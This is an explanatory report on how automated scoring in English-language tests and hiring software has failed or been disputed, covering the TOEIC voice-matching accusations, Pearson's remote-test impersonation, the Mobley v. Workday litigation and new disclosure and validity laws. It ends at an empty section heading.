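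Cambridge English at first planned to raise every score that was too low but lower only some that were too high. It corrected all of them after Ofqual raised concerns. The fine is about £14 for each person with a wrong result, and Cambridge English spent over £6 million more on refunds, support and repairs. IELTS apologised and said it had added new controls (Camden, 2026, *Cambridge fined £875k for automated test blunder*).

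Cambridge English could work out whose scores were wrong, and by how much, because each question had a right answer, whereas spoken answers can't be checked against an answer key.

### An Irish vet's speaking score

In August 2017 the Guardian reported that Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet and native English speaker with two university degrees, had failed the speaking part of PTE Academic. She wanted to live permanently in Australia and needed 79 points, but scored 74. Pearson denied that anything was wrong with the test or its scoring software, and said the Australian immigration authorities required a very high score.

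*Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, notes that fluent speakers would normally score 67 or above on a Pearson speaking test. By that standard, the software had rated Kennedy as fluent, but Australia required a higher score.

But a high pass mark doesn't show that 74 was the right score. The software may have misjudged her accent, she may have hesitated, or the recording may have been poor. Pearson could have checked the score by having trained raters mark the same recording.

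### Impersonation in Pearson's online test

Pearson's next problem was that people other than the registered candidates were answering the test questions. Its software may still have scored those answers correctly.

In January 2022 Pearson introduced an at-home version of PTE Academic. It accounted for less than 5% of PTE tests, and candidates could not use it for a visa. In 2023 other people began taking the test in candidates' places, getting past the remote supervision. Ofqual's *Pearson* (2025), the notice of a £750,000 fine, describes how the company responded.

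The number of online tests more than doubled between January and June 2023. From May, universities in the UK and Australia increasingly told Pearson that students' English didn't match their scores. The universities could notice this because they dealt with the students directly, while Pearson had only the recordings and its security checks. Pearson had no rule requiring a new risk assessment when demand rose suddenly, and it didn't restrict the test until 7 July.

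Pearson revoked 9,910 results in bulk, including 5,073 that universities and other institutions had already verified. It had examined a sample and concluded that it could find signs of malpractice in 99% of the cases its new security criteria picked out. If the other 1% were genuine, about 99 of the revoked results belonged to honest candidates.

Pearson also offered free retests at secure centres. Of the 276 people who took one after losing their result, 11 (4%) scored about as high as they had online, and Ofqual concludes that Pearson had revoked some genuine results. Applying that rate to all 9,910 would give about 395 people. This estimate is probably too high, because honest candidates had more reason to accept a retest, though some may have taken another company's test instead. Pearson upheld no appeals. It withdrew the online test in November 2023.

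### The TOEIC accusations

Pearson's candidates lost a test result. A decade earlier, the UK government had cancelled people's visas over similar accusations.

The UK accepted another ETS test, the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), for visas until 2014. In February that year, the BBC programme Panorama showed impostors taking candidates' speaking tests and supervisors reading out the answers to multiple-choice tests. Criminals ran some of the test centres where this happened.

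At the request of the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, ETS used voice recognition software to look for the same voice under several names. The software flagged 58,464 (88%) of 66,471 tests in the UK and abroad. Two trained listeners checked each match and rejected any they doubted, which left 33,735. ETS then looked at the pattern of results at each test centre and reclassified some tests.

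According to the National Audit Office, ETS classified 58% of 58,459 UK tests as "invalid" and 39% as "questionable". "Invalid" meant that ETS saw clear evidence of cheating. A test could be "questionable" simply because many others at the same centre were invalid.

The Home Office cancelled the visas of people with invalid results and let those with questionable results take another test. According to the High Court judgment in *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (Williams, 2026), the Home Office cancelled or refused permission to stay in over 40,000 cases. By March 2019, at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, including about 2,500 whom the government forcibly removed, though some may have left for other reasons. For two years the Home Office relied on the voice matches without asking an independent expert how accurate they were.

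There is strong evidence of large-scale cheating. Of the invalid speaking tests, 92% had the scores of fluent speakers, while the tests that ETS cleared had an ordinary spread of scores. By 2019, courts had convicted 25 people of organising the fraud. But 100 people with invalid results had scored below the level they needed to study in the UK, which is odd if they had used an impostor to pass.

### How many people were innocent

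The first expert estimate, in a 2015 report for the National Union of Students, was that the software might have misclassified between 1% and 20% of recordings and that human listeners could be wrong up to 30% of the time. In 2016 the Home Office's expert put the final error rate well below 1%. He started from a 2% error rate in a trial on TOEFL and reasoned that the listeners, who rejected 42% of the software's matches, would have removed most of the mistakes.

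Applied to the 33,663 invalid UK results, and counting one person per result, the estimates give very different totals:

| Estimate | Error rate | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office's expert, 2016 | Below 1% | Fewer than 337 |
| Immigration tribunal, 2022 | At most 3% | Up to 1,010 |
| Student union's expert, software alone | Up to 20% | Up to 6,733 |

The last figure does not account for the human check. The student union's own expert suggested a figure of up to 2,000 people. He may have multiplied 20% by 30% to get 6%, which gives about 2,020.

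Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how accurate its listeners were, and neither could listen to many recordings. ETS had no control group of candidates it knew to be honest.

Even a known error rate wouldn't settle the number. The share of accused people who are innocent also depends on how many people cheated:

$$\text{innocent share} = \frac{hf}{hf + (1-h)d}$$

Here $h$ is the share of candidates who are honest, $f$ is the share of honest candidates whom the check wrongly flags, and $d$ is the share of cheats it catches. Suppose $f$ is 1% and $d$ is 90%. At a centre where half the candidates cheat, about 1% of those flagged are innocent. At a centre where 5% cheat, about 17% of those flagged are innocent. A flagged candidate's claim of innocence should therefore carry more weight if she took the test at a centre with little other evidence of fraud.

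A correct voice match could also lead to a false accusation if someone had attached the wrong recording to a candidate's name. Some students who obtained their recordings heard another person's voice. This could mean they had used an impostor or the file wasn't theirs. The files lacked the original time, date and location stamps that might have shown which. One student had bank records placing him in London on a day when the Home Office said he had taken the test in Leicester. Officials told him this didn't prove his innocence, because an impostor could have taken the test for him.

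### Appeals and compensation

By March 2019, people with invalid or questionable results had won about 3,600 first-level appeals, around 40% of those the courts decided. Many won on human rights grounds, for instance because they had a British child, so winning didn't always clear someone of cheating. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. In 17% of those, the person proved their innocence, and in another 57% the government failed to prove cheating.

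The courts have since become more confident in the voice evidence. In 2016 the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, found it only just strong enough to require an answer from the accused. In 2022 the tribunal called the evidence "amply sufficient" to prove cheating if nothing credible contradicted it, and said there was no proper basis for an error rate above 3%. The tribunal upheld that view in 2024 after hearing more about how test centres could have swapped recordings without candidates' knowledge. It accepted that this was possible but found little evidence that it had happened.

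The burden on an accused person is now heavy. According to the Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS) casework instructions*, the Court of Appeal has said that even consistent testimony, given with apparent conviction, isn't enough on its own.

In the latest ruling, in June 2026, Williams considered three men's claims for damages against the Home Office. Two of them, Naveed Khan and Ashiqur Rahman, had successfully appealed against the cheating allegations, and the government hadn't challenged those decisions. The judge ruled that the government couldn't defend itself against their claims by accusing them of the same fraud again.

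Mosaraf Hossain lost his university place in 2014. The day before his appeal hearing in 2019, the Home Office gave him permission to stay, which ended the case. He went to the tribunal anyway, hoping to clear his name. Because no tribunal has decided whether he cheated, the Home Office may still argue that he did. The ruling doesn't decide that question or award anyone damages.

Garden Court Chambers, where two of the men's barristers practise, welcomes the judgment in *No second bite of the cherry for Home Office* as the first to hold that civil courts must respect the outcome of these immigration appeals. The Home Office has settled several linked claims, two of them between the April hearing and the judgment. Eastern Eye reports that claimants have criticised the lack of a general settlement scheme. The government recovered £1.6 million from an ETS subsidiary, after spending an estimated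 £21 million on the affair.

### The planned remote Home Office test

The Home Office now wants most people to take its new English test for immigration, the Home Office English Language Test (HOELT), at home. The original tender, in August 2024, planned for test centres with supervisors and identity checks, according to BUILA's *HOELT tender explores digital tests*. By November 2025 the Home Office (2025) was asking for a "fully remote" service. The test will have one version for speaking and listening and another that adds reading and writing.

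A remote test would save people from travelling to one of the current system's 268 centres in 142 countries. It would also remove the local centre staff who made the TOEIC fraud possible. But the supplier would have to identify candidates and watch for hidden helpers through the candidates' own computers, which Pearson failed to do in 2023.

IELTS withdrew from the competition on 17 March 2026. Its owners, Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the British Council and the education company IDP, said the plan didn't meet their standards for security, quality and integrity. IELTS (2026) argues that fully remote tests have trouble meeting those standards consistently, especially when a visa depends on the result. The partners have a commercial interest in keeping tests in centres, where they already operate, but the Pearson case supports their concern.

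The Home Office minister Lord Hanson has acknowledged the danger of impersonation. In a parliamentary answer republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), he said that every way of delivering a test carries a risk of fraud. He promised a two-stage identity check, monitoring during the test and up to 15 months of trials before launch.

The Home Office had expected to choose a supplier on 16 November 2026. It was still assessing bids on 25 November and had published no award by the next day, according to *Who will win the £816 million HOELT contract?* (2026), an article by the test-preparation company PrepEx. Duolingo has welcomed the move to remote testing, but there is no public confirmation that it made a final bid. In January a minister expected the test to start in late 2027 or early 2028.

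The trials could provide a control group, which ETS never had. The Home Office could recruit volunteers whose identities it has confirmed, ask some to take the test honestly and others to use impostors, and count the mistakes in both groups. If 2% of candidates cheat and the checks catch 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of honest people, about 35% of those flagged will be innocent. Flagged candidates would need a quick way to retake the test under supervision before anyone cancelled their visas.

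## Lawsuits and complaints over hiring software

Rejected job applicants often don't know whether software scored them, unlike the people the Home Office accused over TOEIC, who knew which test was used against them. A lawsuit is one of the few ways to find out, because it lets applicants demand a company's internal records. But court documents vary a lot in how much they prove.

Suppose the payroll clerk believes that a CV ranker rejected her because of her age, and she sues. The allegations in her complaint are only her side of the story. The company will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case, a kind of motion that Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls a legal "So what?" The judge then assumes that her factual claims are true and decides whether the conduct she describes would plausibly break the law. If the clerk wins, she can only continue her case.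 If the company then pays her to settle, the case usually ends without anyone deciding who was right. A judge or jury makes findings of fact only after weighing the evidence from both sides. *Mobley v. Workday*, one of the most closely watched cases about hiring software, hasn't reached that stage after nearly four years.

### Amazon's abandoned CV tool

The best-known example of biased hiring software comes from a news report rather than a lawsuit. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described a project that Amazon began in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. His sources were five unnamed people familiar with the project.

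Amazon had trained the models on CVs it received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 its staff had noticed that the models were not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and CVs from graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on men's CVs, such as "executed".

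A model can do this without being given an applicant's sex, because words that appear mostly on women's CVs carry much the same information. Amazon made the models neutral to the words it had found, but couldn't be sure they wouldn't rely on others.

Besides being biased, Amazon's models often recommended unqualified people, with results that seemed almost random. The tool therefore seems to have failed on validity as well as fairness, though most accounts cover only the bias. Amazon disbanded the team behind it by early 2017.

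Dastin's article is good evidence that a model can learn a bias from old CVs, but it doesn't establish that any woman lost a job because of the tool. His sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. He gives no selection rates, so nobody can calculate an impact ratio.

### iTutorGroup's age limits

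In May 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants in 2020.

According to the EEOC, the company rejected one applicant who gave her real date of birth, then offered her an interview when she reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details. Name-swap tests use the same method. A single pair of applications would prove little about a model whose scores vary at random, but a fixed age limit produces the same result every time.

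iTutorGroup settled in August 2023 for $365,000, which works out at less than $1,825 per rejected applicant. It denied wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't establish that the EEOC's account was correct.

The alleged rule needed no machine learning, since a spreadsheet can compare a date of birth with a cutoff. Many law firms and news outlets nevertheless called this the EEOC's first settlement over AI in hiring. Somebody would also have had to choose the cutoff ages, so the claim is of intentional discrimination. The case therefore offers little evidence about software that learns for itself which applicants to prefer.

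### Derek Mobley's claims and the vendor as agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Many large employers use Workday's software to collect and process job applications. Mobley hadn't applied to work at Workday itself, so he first had to show that a software vendor could be liable.

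Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it lacked detail, but let him revise it. In the new version, he said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and been rejected every time. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Hewlett Packard Enterprise turned him down for a job whose requirements allegedly matched those of the contract job he was already doing there.

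The number of rejections is weaker evidence than it seems. A Workday witness testified that the company's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). If every application had the same chance of an offer, about 7.6%, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be

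$$\left(1 - \frac{27}{356}\right)^{100} \approx 0.0004$$

or about 1 in 2,700. But chances vary a lot between jobs and applicants. If Mobley's chance was 2% each time because he applied for popular jobs, he would fail 100 times in a row about 13% of the time. The speed of some rejections is better evidence that software was involved, but a simple filter set by the employer could be just as fast.

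Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, found the number and timing of the rejections sufficient at the motion-to-dismiss stage and allowed the adverse impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country had held that a company can be liable in its own right when an employer hands it a traditional function such as hiring. Mobley had alleged that Workday's customers did this by letting its software recommend some applicants and reject others.

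Workday argued that the federal appeals court covering California had already rejected this kind of liability. Lin replied that the earlier case concerned individual supervisors, whom their employers control closely, and that nobody alleged customers controlled Workday's algorithms that closely.

She also asked the company's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer agreed that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Without agent liability, then, it appeared that nobody would be liable for the discrimination.

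Under Lin's theory, a vendor is an employer's agent only if its software takes part in the decision instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the oldest, the maker of the spreadsheet isn't the employer's agent. This limit would probably have protected a vendor in a case like iTutorGroup's. Lin rejected two of Mobley's other arguments, that Workday was an employment agency and that it intended to discriminate.

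### The age claim in May 2025

Mobley then asked to pursue the age claim as a collective action, which people with similar claims must choose to join, unlike a class action, which usually includes them unless they opt out. Lin agreed on 16 May 2025 in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for preliminary certification as a "low bar". Lin didn't weigh the evidence, and the main effect of her order was that potential members would receive notice that they could join.

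The collective consists of people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday from 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, a person must meet three conditions:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application
- the result was not a recommendation to hire
- Workday passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically

The second condition is hard to apply. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a CV with those in a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" label could count as a denied recommendation, but left the two sides to work out the cutoff.

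Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, that customers decide whether to switch on its AI features, and that the applicants had different qualifications. Lin answered that the applicants' claims raised a common question, whether the AI system disadvantages people over 40. She ruled that an overall effect could still support the claim, even though the answer might vary between employers.

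Pooled figures can mislead, though, as they did for pymetrics. To make a convincing case, the plaintiffs would need statistics comparing older and younger people who applied for the same jobs.

Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might be able to join. Lin didn't think this justified withholding the notice. In July 2025 she added applicants scored by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

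### The June 2026 ruling on California law

Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination law's ban on adverse impact doesn't protect job applicants. Judge Lin disagreed in March 2026, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let the company appeal early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

By then the plaintiffs had added claims of race, sex and age discrimination under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the Act didn't apply because many of the applicants live in other states. On 22 June 2026 Lin let these claims continue because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also rejected the argument that Workday can be liable only if its customers are. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under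 California case law a vendor is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf.

The same ruling allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and survived cancer, to proceed. She alleges that hiring software can reject applicants because of signs of medical leave or recovery. A gap in a CV could therefore act as a proxy for illness, much as the word "women's" did for sex in Amazon's models.

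Lin threw out another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it uses the tools in its own hiring. Both went beyond the changes she had allowed the plaintiffs to make. She did not rule on whether the software is biased in either decision.

If courts uphold vendor liability, it could matter more than any single payout, because a vendor can repair a biased ranker for every customer, while an employer can usually only switch it off. The strongest objection to holding vendors liable is that they don't control how customers use a score. One recruiter may read every application labelled "low" and another may read none, so the same software could have very different effects.

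### Workday's November 2026 filings

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday filed its opposition and a separate motion to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. The two sides disagree on almost every step between an application and a rejection:

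| Question | Plaintiffs | Workday |
|---|---|---|
| Who rejects applicants? | The software takes part in the decision by recommending some people over others | Recruiters and managers at each employer |
| Is there one practice to challenge? | Yes, Workday's AI recommendation system | No, there are three features from two companies, trained on different data and set up by each customer |
| Did the AI score the people who joined? | Fast or overnight rejections suggest automation | For the overwhelming majority, there is no evidence that it did |
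| What does the AI look for? | People like the employer's current staff, which can repeat old biases | Job qualifications, not protected characteristics |

The three features are Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Fetch seems quite different from the other two, which score new applicants, so grouping all three together could weaken the plaintiffs' case for a single class.

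Each side is probably right about who decides at some employers. Experiments with real recruiters suggest that a person can make the final choice and still rely heavily on the software's summary. But this is an average tendency, so it can't show what happened at a particular company.

Workday also compared the outcomes described in the plaintiffs' own declarations. They had applied to 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that hadn't, and they reported rejection or silence from both kinds. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats rejection itself as proof of bias. It doesn't show that the features are harmless, though, since most applications fail anywhere. A better test would ask whether the gap between younger and older applicants is wider where the features are on:

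$$\text{effect} = (s_{\text{young}} - s_{\text{old}})_{\text{on}} - (s_{\text{young}} - s_{\text{old}})_{\text{off}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of each group who get an interview. Suppose employers that use the features interview 20% of younger and 14% of older applicants, while the others interview 20% and 18%. The gaps are 6 and 2 points, so the features are associated with a gap that is 4 points wider. Employers that buy AI features may differ in other ways, so comparing the same employers before and after they switched the features on would be better still.

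The 112 employers that had switched on a feature are also relevant to the "no evidence" argument. They make up about 18% of the employers in the declarations, so someone who applied to ten employers chosen at random from the declarations would have about an 87% chance of applying to at least one of the 112. That employer might not have used the feature for that job, however, and the probability doesn't show which of the 15,000 people the AI scored. Those people may need their individual records to stay in the case.

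The plaintiffs have a more serious problem with the age claim. They have to show that the software caused a disparity, but Workday says their expert declined to give an opinion on causation and didn't analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it. If that is accurate, 15,000 people have joined a claim that still lacks its central statistic, a measure of the disparity by age. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

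### What discovery can uncover

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents and data. Someone testing a product from outside can change a CV and watch the score, but can't tell how an employer set up the product or what happened to real applicants. Workday has some of that information. It told Lin that it can see which customers have switched on AI features and, if the customer agrees, look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. If the plaintiffs also had rejection times and records of recruiters' activity, they might be able to show whether anyone read an application before the employer rejected it.

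In practice they have obtained much less. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests. The plaintiffs had argued that legal privilege protects conversations with lawyers, not the underlying facts (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Workday replied that its lawyers had selected the data. Beeler agreed that the privilege covered the data, the testing code and the results, according to the law firm Houston Harbaugh.

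Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026), another law firm, explains that under Workday's contracts each customer owns its data, so Workday doesn't legally control it. But some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this themselves.

The plaintiffs did win access to reports that Workday had prepared for the government about its own workforce. Since Workday uses its own AI tools, Beeler thought the reports might show whether the company knew of possible disparities. The reports are a poor substitute for applicants' scores, because the make-up of a workforce doesn't show whom the software turned away.

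The plaintiffs' lawyers are to blame for some of the missing evidence. In January 2026, two days before their request for class certification was due, Lin wrote that the record strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) notes that they had received a list of Workday's customers three months earlier but hadn't subpoenaed any of them. They also appeared to have left whole volumes of documents unopened for months.

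A Workday spokesperson told HR Dive that the company rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. Beeler held that mentioning the tests in public doesn't waive privilege over them, so Workday can advertise them without showing the plaintiffs the results. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to put bias testing under their lawyers' direction to get the same protection. Privilege may encourage companies to test honestly, because they needn't fear giving evidence to an opponent, but it may also keep outsiders from seeing the most informative tests.

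### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman identified as D.K. She was working for Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, when she applied for a promotion there in 2024. She says Intuit made her record a HireVue video interview and refused her request for captions written by a person. After Intuit turned her down, she received feedback telling her to practise "active listening".

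According to the complaint, automated speech recognition works worse for deaf speakers and for people who speak some Indigenous varieties of English. This is plausible, since such software makes more mistakes with unfamiliar accents, but it doesn't show that the complainant missed the promotion because of a transcription error.

Both companies deny the claims. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue said the complaint was based on the mistaken assumption that Intuit had used one of HireVue's AI assessments. If HireVue is right, software never scored D.K. The complaint about captions would remain, since a deaf applicant may need them to follow a recorded interview whether a person or software judges it. Intuit's account settings should show which HireVue features it had switched on, but only an investigator or a court could make the companies produce them.

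### Eightfold's scores as consumer reports

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, which makes software for ranking applicants, in a California court in January 2026. They argued that the company's scores are consumer reports, like the background checks that employers buy from outside agencies, and did not allege discrimination.

Kistler and Bhaumik's complaint says that Eightfold collects information about applicants from sources other than their applications and scores their fit for a job from 0 to 5. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to tell an applicant and get permission before obtaining a consumer report. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must provide a copy, and the applicant can dispute any errors. Kistler and Bhaumik say they got none of this. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that applicants choose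 to share or that its customers provide.

The case against Eightfold depends largely on whether it supplies reports about people or only software that employers use to process their own applications. Collecting outside information would make it look more like a background-check agency. Its defense is stronger if it scores only what the applicant sent to the employer.

The plaintiffs can win this kind of case without an impact ratio or an expert on causation. A win wouldn't show that the scores are biased or invalid, but it would give applicants some of the information that Mobley's lawyers have struggled to get through discovery. If a parser had turned the payroll clerk's six years of experience into two, she could see the mistake and challenge it before the employer rejected her.

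## What laws outside New York City require vendors and employers to show

Several newer laws outside New York City give applicants some of the information they would otherwise have to sue for. Others require employers to report results, keep records or let a person reconsider a rejection. Very few require anyone to show that a score predicts job performance.

### The federal retreat and the claims that survive

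In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give adverse-impact cases low priority. The EEOC then gave its staff until the end of September to close pending complaints based only on adverse impact.

Applicants can still sue under Title VII without the EEOC's help. A rejected applicant files a charge with the agency, receives a letter allowing her to sue, and goes to court. Applicants can also still bring state claims. In Illinois, for instance, they can file a charge with the state or sue, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*. But they lose an investigator who can demand an employer's records at public expense. This is a serious loss, since the plaintiffs suing Workday still lack data on applicants' ages after nearly four years.

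The EEOC has also proposed to stop collecting large employers' reports on the make-up of their workforces. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition Opposing Trump Administration’s Proposal* (2026), 22 attorneys general object that federal and state agencies need the reports to investigate discrimination. Losing the reports would matter less for investigating hiring software, because they cover an employer's workers and not the applicants its software rejected.

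### What each law asks for

Some of these duties haven't started yet:

| Law | Start | Notice | Outcome statistics | Validity or accuracy | Human review | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois video interview law | 2020 | Yes, with consent | Race and ethnicity, if software alone picks who gets an in-person interview | No | No | Before the interview |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | January 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
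| California employment regulations | October 2025 | No | Optional, but can count as evidence | To defend adverse impact | No | No |
| California privacy rules | January 2027 | Yes | No | To avoid offering an opt-out | An appeal can replace the opt-out | On request |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Yes | No | Vendor lists known limitations | On request | After a rejection |
| Connecticut | October 2027 for notices | Yes | Optional, but can count as evidence | No | No | Before the decision |
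| EU AI Act | December 2027 | Yes | Bias checks, unpublished | Yes | Yes | On request |
| UK data protection law | In force | Yes | No | General duty of accuracy | For fully automated decisions | On request |

Colorado's law has changed the most. Its first version, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced the law in May, before it took effect. The new version drops the duty of care, along with mandatory impact assessments and risk-management programmes (Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*). Companies must instead tell applicants what happened with their applications.

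### Notice and explanation

The laws differ on how much weight a score must carry before an employer has to disclose it. New York City's law applies if the score outweighs every other criterion, but not if the score, a recruiter's opinion and a work sample count equally.

Colorado's law probably covers both cases, because it applies to any output that is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*, 2026). California's privacy rules may cover neither, because they apply only when software decides without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). A recruiter counts as involved if she understands the score, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

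California's privacy rules protect only state residents, so they don't cover the clerk in Manila. Colorado's definition of who is protected seems to include anyone a company considers for an opportunity in the state, wherever that person lives.

In Colorado, an employer only needs to post a prominent public notice before a hiring decision. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then ask for the product's name and version and the sources of its data. Applicants can also correct factual errors, such as a parser's mistake about their years of experience, but they can't demand a correction to the score itself.

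The state's draft rules from October 2026 would also require employers to disclose the final score or rank on request. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Jordan Crenshaw objects that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). One applicant's score reveals very little about the model, though a coaching company with thousands of scores might learn a good deal. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

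Connecticut will require employers to disclose more before the decision. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) requires employers that start using a tool on or after 1 October 2027 to give applicants written notice of the product's trade name, the kinds of personal data it will process, where the data come from and how the tool will assess them. An applicant who knows the product's name can at least look for audits and validation studies. Employers can withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so.

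Illinois employers already have to give notice of AI use but don't know exactly what the notice should contain. The state proposed detailed rules in May 2026 and withdrew them within weeks, but the duty stayed in force (Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026)). Under the state's older and clearer video interview law, an employer must tell applicants before a recorded interview that AI may analyse it, explain in general terms how the AI works and which characteristics it uses, and get their consent.

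### Outcome statistics

Since 2022 the Illinois video interview law has also required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they rely solely on AI to choose whom to invite to an in-person interview. The reports cover the applicants they invite, those they don't invite and those they hire, and a state department analyses the figures for racial bias. An employer can avoid this duty by having a recruiter glance at each recommendation, and the experiments with biased advice suggest that the recruiter would often leave the recommendations unchanged.

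The 2026 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act bars AI that discriminates, even unintentionally, according to the National Law Review. It doesn't specify how employers should prevent this (Foley's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, 2025). An employer could comply without calculating impact ratios, but would then learn of a problem only when somebody complained.

California and Connecticut try to encourage testing without requiring it. California's employment regulations make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case, including the testing's quality, recency and results, and the employer's response. Connecticut's law lists much the same factors. An employer with good results therefore has a reason to produce them in court, while one with bad results will probably try to keep them private, as Workday has kept its tests under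 legal privilege.

Anyone who calculates these statistics needs to know applicants' sex and race. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, found in audits published in November 2024 that some recruitment tools guessed both from people's names instead of asking. It concluded that such guesses aren't accurate enough to monitor bias. HireVue's method of guessing race from video stills would have the same problem.

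The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the vendors it audited accepted all of them at least partly. Some tools had let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. Others had collected more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely in databases without people's knowledge. An auditor can find these faults by reading documents and checking a product's settings. The audits didn't establish whether any tool picked good employees, though the ICO criticised a lack of accuracy testing.

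### Validity and accuracy

A ranker that recommended everyone born on an even-numbered day would face few obstacles under the state laws described so far. Its impact ratios would be close to 1, so a California employer wouldn't have to defend it as job-related. A Colorado vendor would have to disclose the tool's "known limitations", but might not know of any if it had never tested the tool.

California's privacy rules come closer to requiring evidence of validity. From January 2027, businesses must let people opt out of fully automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them. Zweifel-Keegan notes that a hiring or admissions tool is exempt if the business uses it only to assess ability to perform and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that claims the exemption would presumably need some evidence that the tool works. An employer that involves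 a recruiter in the decision doesn't need the exemption, because the requirement covers only fully automated decisions.

The EU's AI Act makes accuracy a condition of selling certain tools. It classes AI as high-risk if its intended use can seriously affect people's lives. The list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and determining admission to education, so a machine-scored language test sold for university admissions probably qualifies. A vendor can't avoid this classification by calling its ranking a preliminary step, because the exemption for such steps doesn't cover systems that profile people.

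The vendor of a high-risk system must use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and check them for bias. The system must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the vendor must state in the instructions. For hiring and education tools, the vendor generally assesses its own compliance. The EU postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Most systems already on the market by that date will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

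The effect of the accuracy duty will depend on what vendors compare their scores with. HireVue's scores correlated 0.66 with trained raters' marks but only 0.24 with job performance. A vendor that says its product scores communication skills could report agreement with raters, but one that claims to predict who will succeed in a job ought to report the correlation with job performance. If a regulator accepted agreement with human raters as evidence for both claims, vendors could choose the easier test.

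### The ban on inferring emotions

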